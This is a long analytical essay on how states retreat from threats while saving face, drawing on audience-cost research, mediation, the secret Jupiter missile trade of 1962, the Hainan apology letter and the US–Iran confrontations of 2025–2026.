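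Voters turned against Jimmy Carter during the Iran hostage crisis. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and in December 76% of Americans approved of Carter's handling of the crisis. By January, 58% thought he should have taken stronger action. He threatened military action only in April 1980, after the public had become more hawkish. A rescue mission failed a week later, and he took no further military action. In June, 74% rated his handling negatively, and he lost the presidency in November.

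Snyder and Borghard found complaints that Carter was weak and ineffective, but none that directly accused him of breaking his word. They acknowledge that pollsters never asked whether he had, so the lack of such complaints is only modest evidence. Still, Americans had wanted tougher action before Carter made the threat, which suggests that an excuse for not carrying it out would not have saved him.

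Their hardest case was India's border dispute with China, which led to war in 1962. In 1959 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his uncompromising diplomatic correspondence with Beijing, and the public was furious with China. He reportedly told a colleague that if he gave up the territory, "I shall no longer be Prime Minister of India". On this account, though, his own words had not trapped him. He had persuaded Indians that compromise was wrong, so they did not need to hold him to a promise. He also ordered troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest had died down, and both he and the public expected India to win.

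Leaders also avoid the trap by leaving themselves room to retreat. In an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no case in which a leader used a threat to create a new commitment. Governments usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences", and those that issued clear ultimatums had almost always decided to fight already.

Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012) after examining a dozen great-power crises. He argued that democratic leaders prefer not to tie their hands, that opponents ignore them when they do, and that other factors better explain how crises end. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that Trachtenberg had overlooked nearly two decades of work on the theory and that many of his cases were unpersuasive. Slantchev also argued that the theory does not say democracies are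 better at generating audience costs. That is a better defense of the mathematical model than of Fearon, who thought democracies were especially well suited to tying their hands.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, also doubted the theory but were less confident in the evidence than its other critics. They argued that tracing decisions through a crisis is much less effective at detecting audience costs than Trachtenberg and others believed, because a penalty can shape a crisis even when no leader is punished. If leaders keep their threats vague because they fear being caught out, the historian finds vague threats and no punished leaders. Snyder and Borghard answer that some leaders do get caught, as Eden did, and that we can see what happened to them.

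The experiments and the histories can both be right if the public does punish leaders for breaking a threat but usually cares more about the policy itself. A survey draws attention to the broken threat, while people in a real crisis also have prices, casualties and the next election to think about. A coercing state that is designing an exit should therefore first find out whether the target's public wants to go on fighting. If it does not, its government may need little more than a plausible reason to stop. If it does, terms that give the public some of what it wanted will help more than a clever excuse for the broken vow.

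### Mediators and courts

A government can also let an outsider propose the retreat. Terms that would look like surrender if they came from the enemy may be acceptable from the United Nations, the pope or a panel of judges. People who cannot assess the terms themselves may take a neutral party's support as a sign that the terms are fair, and the leader can blame the outsider for the unpopular parts.

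Todd Allee and Paul Huth tested this argument for courts in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), using nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory. A leader who can safely make concessions in direct talks has less reason to go to court, because that means giving up control over the result. Allee and Huth found that leaders were significantly more likely to seek a legal ruling when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition or when the dispute mattered a great deal to people at home. Kyle Beardsley found a comparable pattern for mediation in *Pain, Pressure and Political Cover* (2010), using data on international crises. Governments that were likely to face a backlash at home for making concessions were more likely to bring in a mediator.

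Both studies show which leaders turn to outsiders, but they do not measure whether the public then forgives the concession. Leaders may also have other reasons for going to court, such as a strong legal case or a wish to delay. Quek and Johnston's experiment is more direct evidence because they measured approval and found that UN mediation raised it, although they tested only one imaginary dispute.

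Mediation helped Argentina back down without losing face in its Beagle Channel dispute with Chile, after arbitration had failed to do so. The two countries had asked arbitrators to decide who owned three small islands near Cape Horn, and in 1977 the arbitrators awarded them to Chile. Argentina's military government declared the decision void and came close to invading in December 1978. Pope John Paul II then offered to mediate. The treaty the two countries signed in 1984 left the islands with Chile but limited how much of the surrounding sea it could claim, and about four-fifths of Argentine voters approved it in a referendum.

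The pope's involvement may have made the loss easier to accept, but Argentina also gained something at sea that the arbitrators had not given it, and the generals had by then fallen from power after losing the Falklands War. The elected government that signed the treaty had not started the dispute or made any vow that signing would break.

An outsider can help a government back down only if that government wants an excuse to do so. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected much of China's claim to the South China Sea in a case brought by the Philippines. Beijing had refused to take part and dismissed the ruling, although a majority in the poll that The Diplomat reported had approved of UN arbitration for maritime disputes. A coercer that takes a dispute to court over the target's objections may just give the target another decision to defy.

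### Which excuses have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest where researchers have measured approval after the same retreat with and without a particular excuse.

| Kind of cover | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New information | American experiments by Levendusky and Horowitz, and by Levy and colleagues | Nobody challenged the president's account |
| A milder action in place of force | Experiments by Lin-Greenberg and by Quek and Johnston | The opponent may retaliate |
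| Peaceful identity, or the economic cost of war | Quek and Johnston's experiment in China | One imaginary conflict |
| A mediator's proposal | The same experiment, and Beardsley's crisis data | The crisis data do not measure approval |
| A court ruling | Allee and Huth's data on territorial talks | Shows who goes to court, not how the public reacts |

The evidence for many familiar excuses is little more than examples. Snyder and Borghard take several from Snyder and Diesing's study. A government can say that the opponent's action was not the kind it had threatened to punish, or that a concession elsewhere made action unnecessary, as when Germany accepted territory in Cameroon in exchange for giving way on Morocco. It can promise to respond later by spending more on defence. It can also insist that the case is unique and sets no precedent, or that it was following a rule, not yielding to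 duress, as with the plebiscite that decided the future of the Saar.

Governments offered these excuses, but that does not show that anyone believed them. The evidence on secret concessions and deliberately ambiguous terms also comes mainly from case histories. The claim that Vladimir Putin could present almost any outcome in Ukraine as a victory is an inference from his control of the Russian media. That control might help him persuade the public, but it would help less with generals and officials who know what the government gave up.

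## A secret concession: the Jupiter missile trade of 1962

A coercer can secretly give the target something of real value. The United States did this to end the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union publicly agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island. Kennedy also privately promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, on condition that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, kept the promise secret. Kennedy's aides denied for more than 25 years that there had been a bargain.

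The Jupiters were nuclear missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from Turkey, where the Eisenhower administration had agreed in 1959 to place fifteen of them. They took hours to fire, and a sniper could disable one with a single bullet, so they were of little military use except in a first strike. According to Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Kennedy's administration installed them, probably in the autumn of 1961, after a State Department official warned that cancelling them might look weak. In August 1962 Kennedy asked what the Pentagon could do to get them out of Turkey. Bernstein found no order to remove them, though some of Kennedy's aides later wrote that he had given one before the crisis.

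Khrushchev was by then secretly sending missiles to Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in 1961 and was running a covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government. In an essay for the Cold War International History Project, Thomas Blanton writes that American files opened in 1989 support the Soviet claim that the missiles were mainly there to defend Cuba.

Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October. Six days later he announced the discovery on television and imposed a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Many of his advisers had wanted an air strike, but the general who briefed him could not promise it would destroy every missile. An invasion would have been more dangerous than anyone in Washington knew. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet forces had also brought nearly 100 tactical nuclear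 weapons to the island.

### Khrushchev's two offers

Khrushchev began looking for a way out within three days of Kennedy's speech. On 25 October he told the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the Soviet Union might have to dismantle the missile sites and that this would not be capitulation. In return he wanted a firm American pledge not to attack Cuba. His colleagues all agreed, according to the notes in the University of Maryland's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962). A second set of notes in the university's archive adds that Khrushchev would let United Nations inspectors verify the dismantling, but neither set mentions Turkey.

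A note in the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) shows that Khrushchev's private letter reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. the next day. He proposed that Soviet ships carry no more weapons to Cuba and that the United States declare it would not invade Cuba or support an invasion. The need for Soviet "military specialists" in Cuba, as the State Department translated the phrase, would then disappear. He did not quite offer to remove the missiles, but the Americans understood the letter as an offer to do so.

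Kennedy had expected to give up more. That morning he had told the ExComm, the group of advisers managing the crisis, that the missiles would leave Cuba "only by invading or trading". The National Security Archive (2012) reports that a State Department memorandum of 25 October had suggested putting the bases in Cuba and Turkey under United Nations control. Another American paper, in a volume of State Department records, predicted that if the Soviets thought an attack was imminent, they might offer to dismantle their bases in Cuba for a concession that gave them "some prospect of saving face". The paper expressed doubt that the Soviets could frame or time such an offer properly.

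On 27 October Khrushchev increased his demands. He told the Presidium that the Americans probably would not bring themselves to invade, though nobody could guarantee it. If the Soviet Union also obtained the removal of American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, he said, "then we will end up victorious". The University of Maryland notes show that the Presidium approved a new letter to Kennedy and ordered Moscow radio to broadcast it at five that afternoon. In the final text, Khrushchev left out Pakistan and asked only for the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Bernstein wonders whether Khrushchev had read a 25 October newspaper column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann suggesting the same trade, and taken it for a hint from the White House.

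### Kennedy's position on 27 October

The broadcast reached Washington on the most dangerous day of the crisis. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, but another officer calmed him down.

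Kennedy saw that the Soviet demand would sound reasonable. His secret taping system recorded him saying that the United States could hardly invade Cuba, with all the bloodshed that would involve, when it could have removed the Soviet missiles by making a deal over the ones in Turkey. If that became part of the record, he said, "then you don't have a very good war". He worried about how the war would look as well as about the casualties, since a president who had refused such a small concession would have found it hard to defend the deaths that followed.

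Most of Kennedy's advisers disliked an open trade because it would look as if the United States had sold out an ally to protect itself. Bernstein judged that West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands would probably have objected, while Canada would have been delighted and Italy, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Norway would probably have been pleased. The Belgian ambassador to NATO had privately suggested the same exchange two days before Khrushchev demanded it. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered to stand down the American-made Thor missiles in Britain temporarily to help the Russians save face, although he later said that he would have refused the trade over Turkey. Bernstein thinks that even the West German and British governments would have stayed loyal to Washington. If he is right, Kennedy's advisers exaggerated the danger to NATO, though they had a few hours to judge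 it and he was writing 18 years later.

Kennedy answered the first letter in public and the second in private. His *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), which he also gave to the press, welcomed Khrushchev's wish for a settlement and did not take up the demand about Turkey. The Soviets would first have to stop work on the bases and make the weapons unusable under United Nations supervision. In return, the United States would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba.

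### What Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador

While aides prepared the letter, Kennedy met a small group in his office. Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed that Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, tell the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey once the crisis was over. According to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, the nine people who took part agreed to tell no one else. Robert Kennedy was also to warn that any Soviet reference to the promise would cancel it.

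Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Justice Department at about 7:45 that evening. According to the cable Dobrynin sent to Moscow afterwards, published by the National Security Archive, Kennedy told him that generals and others were "itching for a fight" and that American planes would soon start firing back over Cuba. He warned that if the United States bombed the bases in Cuba and killed Soviet personnel, Moscow would surely strike back somewhere in Europe, and millions would die. He then set out the public terms. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that if that was the only remaining obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. He said that withdrawing the bases from Turkey would take at least four to five months because of NATO's procedures, and that the president could say nothing about it in public. He asked for an answer the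 next day, but said this was a request, not an ultimatum.

The historians Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein point out that Robert Kennedy weakened the American threat by admitting that an attack would bring Soviet retaliation. They think he was deliberately asking Dobrynin to help solve a shared problem. Calling the deadline a request also made it easier for Khrushchev to meet, because it let Dobrynin reply that Moscow would never accept an ultimatum.

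Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, gives a different version of the conversation. In it he says there could be no quid pro quo, and that his brother had ordered the missiles out long before and expected them to be gone soon after the crisis. Dobrynin's cable is the better evidence, because he wrote it the same night for superiors who needed to know exactly what the Americans had offered. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, later admitted changing the memoir to hide the bargain.

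| What each side promised | How it made the promise | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba | Public letter | An American pledge not to invade | The missiles left, but Castro refused to admit inspectors |
| The United States would lift the blockade and not invade Cuba | Public letter | Removal under United Nations supervision | The United States did not invade |
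| The United States would remove the Jupiters from Turkey in four to five months | Orally, through Robert Kennedy | Secrecy | The last one came down on 24 April 1963 |

The public pledge not to invade Cuba was weaker than it looked. Rusk thought it restated promises the United States had already made in the United Nations Charter and the Rio Treaty, a defence pact for the Americas. Bernstein found a telegram of 27 October in which another official told American embassies in Latin America that the United States could set the pledge aside if Cuba's violations of accepted norms became flagrant.

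### The fallback through the United Nations

Kennedy also made a plan in case Khrushchev refused a secret deal. That night he asked Rusk to contact Andrew Cordier, a dean at Columbia University who had been a senior aide to U Thant, the United Nations secretary-general. On a signal from Washington, Cordier would urge U Thant to propose publicly that both sides remove their missiles. Kennedy could then have accepted his own idea as if it came from a neutral official. Rusk revealed the plan in a letter that Bundy read aloud at a conference in 1987.

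The day before, Kennedy had approved a similarly disguised message to Castro, which Brazil was to present as its own peace initiative. The message warned that his regime was in great danger unless he expelled the Soviet weapons, and hinted at better relations if he did. The Brazilian envoy reached Havana on 29 October, too late to affect the outcome, because Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles the day before.

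Bernstein, writing before Rusk's letter became public, could not tell whether Kennedy would have accepted an open trade or invaded Cuba. The Cordier plan makes an open trade more likely but does not settle the question, because preparing a proposal did not commit Kennedy to using it. The evidence for the plan is also mostly Rusk's memory after 25 years, since only he and Kennedy knew about it. The plan does show that Kennedy wanted an exit too. He had told the world that the Soviet missiles must go and was under growing pressure to attack, and U Thant could have given him a respectable reason to give up the Jupiters in exchange.

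### Did the concession cause the retreat?

On Sunday 28 October, Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would dismantle the missiles and ship them home. Robert Kennedy had made the promise about Turkey to Dobrynin only hours earlier, and the Presidium's notes from that day suggest that Khrushchev had decided to retreat before he learned of it.

The notes in the Wilson Center's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) begin with Khrushchev saying that Soviet forces had orders to strike back if the Americans attacked. His second point is the decision: "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." He then starts dictating his reply to Kennedy. Dobrynin's report appears only afterwards, under a heading marked as a continuation of the session, with a different list of people present. The defence minister and the foreign minister are on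 the first list but not the second.

These are brief working notes with numbered items out of order, so they may not show the exact sequence of the discussion. But the decision also fits what Khrushchev had told the Presidium three days earlier, that he was ready to give up the missiles in return for a pledge about Cuba alone. Kennedy had now offered that pledge in a letter he released to the press, so the Soviet leadership could learn of it without waiting for Dobrynin's cable.

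Khrushchev also had a new reason to hurry. Castro had written to warn him that an American attack was almost certainly coming within one to three days, and urged him to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. "We had to act very quickly," Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October, according to the University of Maryland's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). By the 28th he feared an invasion that he had thought unlikely the day before, and he accepted less than he had asked for then.

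The main evidence on the other side comes from Khrushchev himself. In a second, private *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* of 28 October, he wrote that all the proposals in his public message took into account Kennedy's agreement to settle the matter of the Turkish bases, and that he had left Turkey out of that message because Robert Kennedy had asked for confidentiality. If that is true, he had read Dobrynin's report before he finished the public message. But he was writing to hold Kennedy to the promise, so he had good reason to present it as part of the deal. Both accounts can be accurate if Khrushchev decided to withdraw before he read the report, then adjusted the wording of the public message he was still drafting.

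Lebow and Stein argue that threats and concessions together succeeded where threats alone might have failed. That remains plausible if the public pledge counts as a concession. The Jupiter promise by itself probably did not cause the retreat, but it may have made the decision easier to defend within the Presidium. It may also have made the decision harder to reverse in the following weeks, when Washington demanded that the Soviets remove their bombers from Cuba as well and Castro refused to cooperate.

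Kennedy could not have known any of this on the Saturday night. In its latest official message, Moscow had demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Giving up obsolete missiles was a small concession to make in case Khrushchev meant it.

### The letter that Robert Kennedy gave back

On 29 October, Dobrynin gave Robert Kennedy a private letter from Khrushchev. It described the Jupiter agreement in writing, including the four-to-five-month timetable for removing the missiles. Robert Kennedy kept the letter overnight and returned it the next day.

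*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) records Robert Kennedy's explanation. He confirmed the understanding but said that the president would not put it into even the most confidential letters. Nobody could tell where such a letter might surface, he said, and its appearance could do "irreparable harm to my political career". He offered his word instead, noting that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to Khrushchev to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. If Dobrynin still had doubts, he could ask Rusk or Llewellyn Thompson, the president's adviser on Soviet affairs. Kennedy said they were the only other people who knew, though at least four others had been in the room when the concession was agreed.

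Dobrynin asked again whether the president confirmed the agreement, and Robert Kennedy said that he did. Dobrynin then took the letter back without waiting for instructions, because he thought refusing would only weaken that assurance. Moscow was already dismantling its own missiles, but it had only a spoken promise that the US government had refused to sign.

In his own top-secret account, Robert Kennedy was much vaguer and avoided writing down the agreement. "The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up" (*The Nation*, 2022) quotes him as telling Dobrynin that he and the president "did not feel correspondence on our conversations was very helpful at this time".

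### Removing the missiles without admitting why

The administration then had to persuade two allies to give up missiles without telling them the reason. William Burr and Leopoldo Nuti describe how it did so in a collection of documents from the National Security Archive (2023). Officials called the withdrawal "modernization". Submarines carrying Polaris missiles would replace the Jupiters and patrol the Mediterranean, where they would be a better deterrent because an enemy could not easily find them. The cover story worked partly because the substitution made military sense. A congressional committee had recommended it in February 1961.

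Italy also had about thirty Jupiters. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed these, but the United States had to remove them too, because withdrawing only the missiles in Turkey would have made the trade too obvious. Keeping the trade secret therefore tripled the number of missiles the United States withdrew. The Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, agreed to the removal in January 1963, and Italy received newer short-range missiles.

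Turkey was harder to persuade. Its foreign minister accepted the plan in January, but the armed forces had the final say, and they valued the Jupiters as visible proof that the United States would defend them. They also had some control over the missiles, since neither government could launch them without the other's approval. Washington would not allow Turkish sailors on the Polaris submarines. In March the Pentagon sent a general to Ankara. The White House cancelled planned cuts in military aid and gave the Turkish forces more, and Washington promised early delivery of fighter-bombers. A Polaris submarine, the *Sam Houston*, visited the port of Izmir on 14 April. Dismantling began the next day, and the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April, just under six months after Robert Kennedy's promise.

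The Air Force officers who took the missiles apart did not know about the bargain. Neither did John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge of the operation. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled telling him not to ask why he was doing it, because "I'm not going to tell you." In March the State Department told its embassies in Ankara and Rome to discourage any comparison with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. It did not want officials to help photographers, but it advised both governments not to stop people from photographing the trucks, since too much mystery would attract attention.

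Kennedy had been protecting the secret since 28 October, the day the crisis ended, when he telephoned the three living former presidents. He told Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into" a deal over Turkey, and told Harry Truman that he had rejected one. In December *The Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account by two of his friends. It quoted Rusk as saying that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and that the Soviets had blinked. It also quoted an unnamed official who accused Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich". This publicly branded Stevenson an appeaser for recommending the exchange of bases that Kennedy had secretly made. According to the historian Gregg Herken, the official was Kennedy, who had pencilled the line into a draft.

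### How the secret came out

Several people learned of the trade or guessed it early. In the spring of 1963, Khrushchev was reading documents to Castro in Moscow and accidentally included a passage that mentioned the missiles in Turkey. The National Security Archive reports that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the American embassy in Rome that Italians suspected a deal. İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told parliament in 1970 that his government had learned in 1963 of a bargain. Khrushchev's memoirs, in a volume published in 1974, stated outright that there had been a deal, but American officials went on denying it.

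The denials gradually ended over the following decade. In 1987 the Kennedy Library began releasing transcripts of the ExComm tapes. In a 1988 book, Bundy acknowledged the private assurance but still maintained that it had not been a deal. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* did not reflect what Robert Kennedy had told him. Sorensen then confessed that the diaries behind the book had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, and that he had taken this out when he edited the book after Robert Kennedy's death. Dobrynin's cables became public in 1994 and 1995.

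### Why secrecy can help both sides

Khrushchev's broadcast made his demand harder to meet. Kennedy could have withdrawn fifteen obsolete missiles as a routine military decision before the broadcast, but withdrawing them afterwards would have looked like giving in to blackmail. Robert Kennedy made this point to Dobrynin when he described public discussion as the president's greatest difficulty.

Kurizaki (2007) modelled this problem in *Efficient Secrecy*. In most earlier models, a leader had to threaten in public to be believed, because only a public threat created an audience cost for backing down. Kurizaki gave the threatened government a domestic audience as well, so a public threat is more believable but also makes yielding more humiliating for that government. He proved that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. Trager (2024) summarises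 the argument in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, writing that states threaten in private to avoid arousing the public in the country they are threatening.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that a government loses 20 by yielding to a threat, and another 15 if its public sees it yield. If it resists, it loses 60 if the coercer attacks and nothing if the coercer was bluffing. It should yield to a private threat if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20/60, or 33%, and to a public threat if it thinks the chance is above 35/60, or 58%. Now suppose that it thinks a private threat has a 40% chance of being real, and the same threat made in public a 55% chance. The government yields to the private threat and resists the public one, even though it finds the public one more believable.

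A concession like the one over the Jupiter missiles can do less damage to the government making it if it stays secret. A private demand or offer can therefore succeed where a public one would fail.

Private messages are useful only if the other side takes them seriously. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) uses more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963 to compare what Soviet leaders said and did with how the White House judged their resolve. Soviet actions affected those judgements most, followed by private statements and then public ones. The study covers only the White House's view of one opponent, but its period includes the Cuban crisis, and some of the same people were judging Soviet signals in both crises.

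The political scientist Austin Carson studied a different use of secrecy, in which enemies hide how far a conflict has already gone. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American airmen. American intelligence detected them, but Washington kept the secret for about half a century, as Lawfare notes in a review of Carson's book *Secret Wars*. Both governments wanted to keep the war limited, and the American public might have demanded retaliation if it had known that Russians were killing American pilots. Carson's earlier article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) describes this kind of secrecy as a way for adversaries to create limits in war that both can sustain.

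In 1962, as in Korea, the rival governments helped each other keep information from people who might have forced them to escalate, though this time the secret was a concession rather than an act of war. Such secrets often become fairly obvious. *Denying the Obvious* examines whether a denial can still save face when everybody knows who is responsible. The Jupiter trade was easier to deny than a covert attack because the missiles left Turkey openly and the administration had to hide only the reason. Italians could suspect the reason and scholars could infer it, but nobody could prove it without documents.

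Because the trade was secret, Khrushchev lost much of what he had wanted from it. He had told the Presidium that removing the bases in Turkey would make the Soviet Union the victor, but he could now describe that victory only to a few colleagues. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy thought it would help Khrushchev to be able to tell the Presidium about Turkey. The rest of the world saw only a retreat. *How JFK Beat Khrushchev in Cuban Missile Crisis*, in the *Moscow Times*, observes that nobody outside connected the retreat with the Jupiters. Khrushchev even told Novotný, a close ally, that he had dropped the demand over Turkey. He still claimed victory, arguing that the Soviet missiles in Cuba had extracted an American promise to leave the island alone.

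Khrushchev had his own reason to keep the trade secret. He had justified the missiles as a defence of Cuba, and trading them for missiles in Turkey made Cuba look like a bargaining chip. Castro drew that conclusion when he learned of the trade in 1963. Withdrawing missiles from Turkey, he later said, "had nothing to do with the defense of Cuba". Khrushchev's wish to avoid that accusation helps explain why he did not reveal the trade after April 1963, when the Jupiters were gone and disclosure could no longer cancel the deal.

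### Misled allies and a misleading lesson

Turkey relied on a false explanation when it gave up weapons it valued. It received aid, aircraft and submarine patrols in return, and it may have been safer without the Jupiters, which would have attracted a Soviet attack in a war. But its leaders could not consider the real bargain, and they felt deceived when they learned of it. Criss argues in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* that the crisis damaged Turkey's relations with Washington and Cuba's with Moscow over future security commitments. An open trade would also have offended many Turks, so secrecy delayed some of this damage, but it added resentment at having been lied to.

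Castro had a different grievance. Khrushchev had agreed to give up the missiles without consulting him, and Castro learned of it from a public announcement. He therefore refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba, which made the supervised removal Kennedy had asked for impossible. Castro did not yet know about the trade involving Turkey. When he found out, it confirmed his belief that the two larger powers had used Cuba as a bargaining chip.

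The secret also distorted what American officials learned from the crisis. About two weeks after the crisis ended, a Pentagon office produced a study of its lessons. The writers, who did not know about the Jupiter promise, attributed the outcome to America's readiness to use force. They concluded that the Soviets had seen "that they were going to face conflict in Cuba and lose".

The Presidium's notes partly support the study. Khrushchev feared an attack, and he had decided to withdraw the missiles from Cuba before the Presidium took up Dobrynin's report. The study was more wrong about Kennedy. Its readers would have thought that he had stood firm until the Soviets backed down, when he had in fact offered to remove the Jupiter missiles and had prepared a second offer in case the Soviets refused the first. Anyone who later proposed a concession to an adversary had to argue against a famous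 success in which, as far as the public knew, the United States had conceded almost nothing.

Blanton lists American decisions that drew on mistaken lessons from the crisis, from the graduated escalation in Vietnam to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Those wars had many other causes, and no one can show that the truth about the Jupiters would have prevented either. But Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963 and sent American combat troops to Vietnam, was not one of the nine people in Kennedy's office on 27 October. Bundy was there, and he stayed on as Johnson's national security adviser. He wrote in 1988 that, as far as he knew, none of the nine had ever told anyone else about the trade.

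## Ambiguous terms that let both sides claim victory

The Kennedy administration could hide the Jupiter trade because it had another believable reason to remove the missiles from Turkey. When two governments have to publish their terms, they can instead choose wording that each will explain differently at home. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger. A government can also end a confrontation with a single limited attack that it announces to the enemy beforehand. It can then tell its public that it retaliated, while the enemy has few or no deaths to avenge.

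Kennedy and Khrushchev had to keep their deal secret, whereas governments that rely on ambiguous terms or strikes with advance warning have to tolerate each other's public claims of victory.

### The Hainan letter of 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American plane landed without permission at a military airfield on the island. China detained the 24 crew members and demanded an apology. Washington thought the fighter had caused the collision and refused to accept blame.

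Ten days after the collision, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, gave the Chinese foreign minister a letter. It said the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, and "very sorry" that the American plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. It did not say who had caused the collision. Chinese state media translated "very sorry" as *shenbiao qianyi*, which is close to a deep apology. Secretary of State Colin Powell said there had been nothing to apologise for, and China released the crew.

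The letter also deferred the dispute over American surveillance flights near China to a later meeting, which settled little, and the flights resumed in May. By then the crew was home. The two governments disagreed about what "very sorry" meant, but the phrase referred to a past event, so neither had to act on it again. An ambiguous promise about future conduct is more likely to break down, because someone eventually has to act on one interpretation of it.

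### Iran's strike on Al Udeid in 2025

On 22 June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, American bombers attacked three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's leaders would have lost face by doing nothing, but killing American soldiers might have brought on a much larger attack. The next day Iran gave notice of a strike and then fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. The Americans had already moved most of their people and aircraft, and nobody was hurt.

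Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that Iran had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs. The matching numbers made it easy for the Iranian public to see the reply as equal, although the bombs had hit nuclear sites and American and Qatari defences shot down nearly all the missiles. President Trump thanked Iran for the "early notice" and within hours announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel. He also called the strike very weak, which could have weakened its effect in Tehran, but Iran's leaders let the remark pass.

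The strike let Iran retaliate without provoking another American attack, which makes it a real-world case of the "backing up" that Lin-Greenberg tested in surveys. It was not the only cause of the ceasefire, since Israel and Iran had their own reasons to stop after twelve days of war.

A strike can go wrong even when the attacker gives warning. In January 2020 the United States killed an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani. Iran warned the Iraqi government, then fired missiles at a base in Iraq that housed American troops. Trump first said that no Americans had been harmed, but doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than a hundred of the troops. A few hours after the launch, an Iranian air defence crew on alert for American retaliation shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

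The strike on Al Udeid ended an exchange of fire but left the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme unresolved. Eight months later, the United States attacked Iran again.

### From the February attack to the June memorandum

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States jointly attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its grip on the Strait of Hormuz (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). Before the war, ships carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas out of the Persian Gulf through the strait. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, but the government survived. By closing the strait, it drove up fuel prices for American voters a few months before the midterm elections. The American and Iranian governments therefore both needed a way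 to stop fighting.

Late on 7 April, 88 minutes before a deadline he had set, Trump announced a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had helped to broker. *Trump Secured a Ceasefire With Iran. Will It Last?* (Lindsay, 2026) describes how the parties contradicted one another within hours. Trump said the ceasefire depended on Iran reopening the strait. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said ships could pass safely "via coordination with Iran's armed forces". Pakistan's prime minister said the ceasefire covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the Iran-allied armed group Hezbollah. Israel and the White House said it did not. Trump claimed a total victory, though he had agreed to negotiate on the basis of an Iranian plan that he had called "not good enough" the day before. The plan included recognition of Iran's control of the strait.

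Most of the bombing stopped, but the economic war continued. According to Iran International (2026), talks in Pakistan ended on 13 April without a breakthrough, and Trump ordered a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Iran was now keeping other countries' ships out of the strait while the United States stopped Iranian ships. In late April the Australian broadcaster SBS reported that only seven ships had crossed the strait in a day, compared with 125 to 140 a day before the war.

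Iran then proposed settling the disputes over the strait and the blockade first and leaving the nuclear talks for later. Washington wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium for at least a decade and to send its enriched stockpile abroad. *Iran offers U.S. deal to reopen strait but postpone nuclear talks* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a source, that Araghchi told the mediators Iran's leaders had not agreed on how to answer these demands. Postponing the question therefore avoided a quarrel within the Iranian government as well as one with the Americans.

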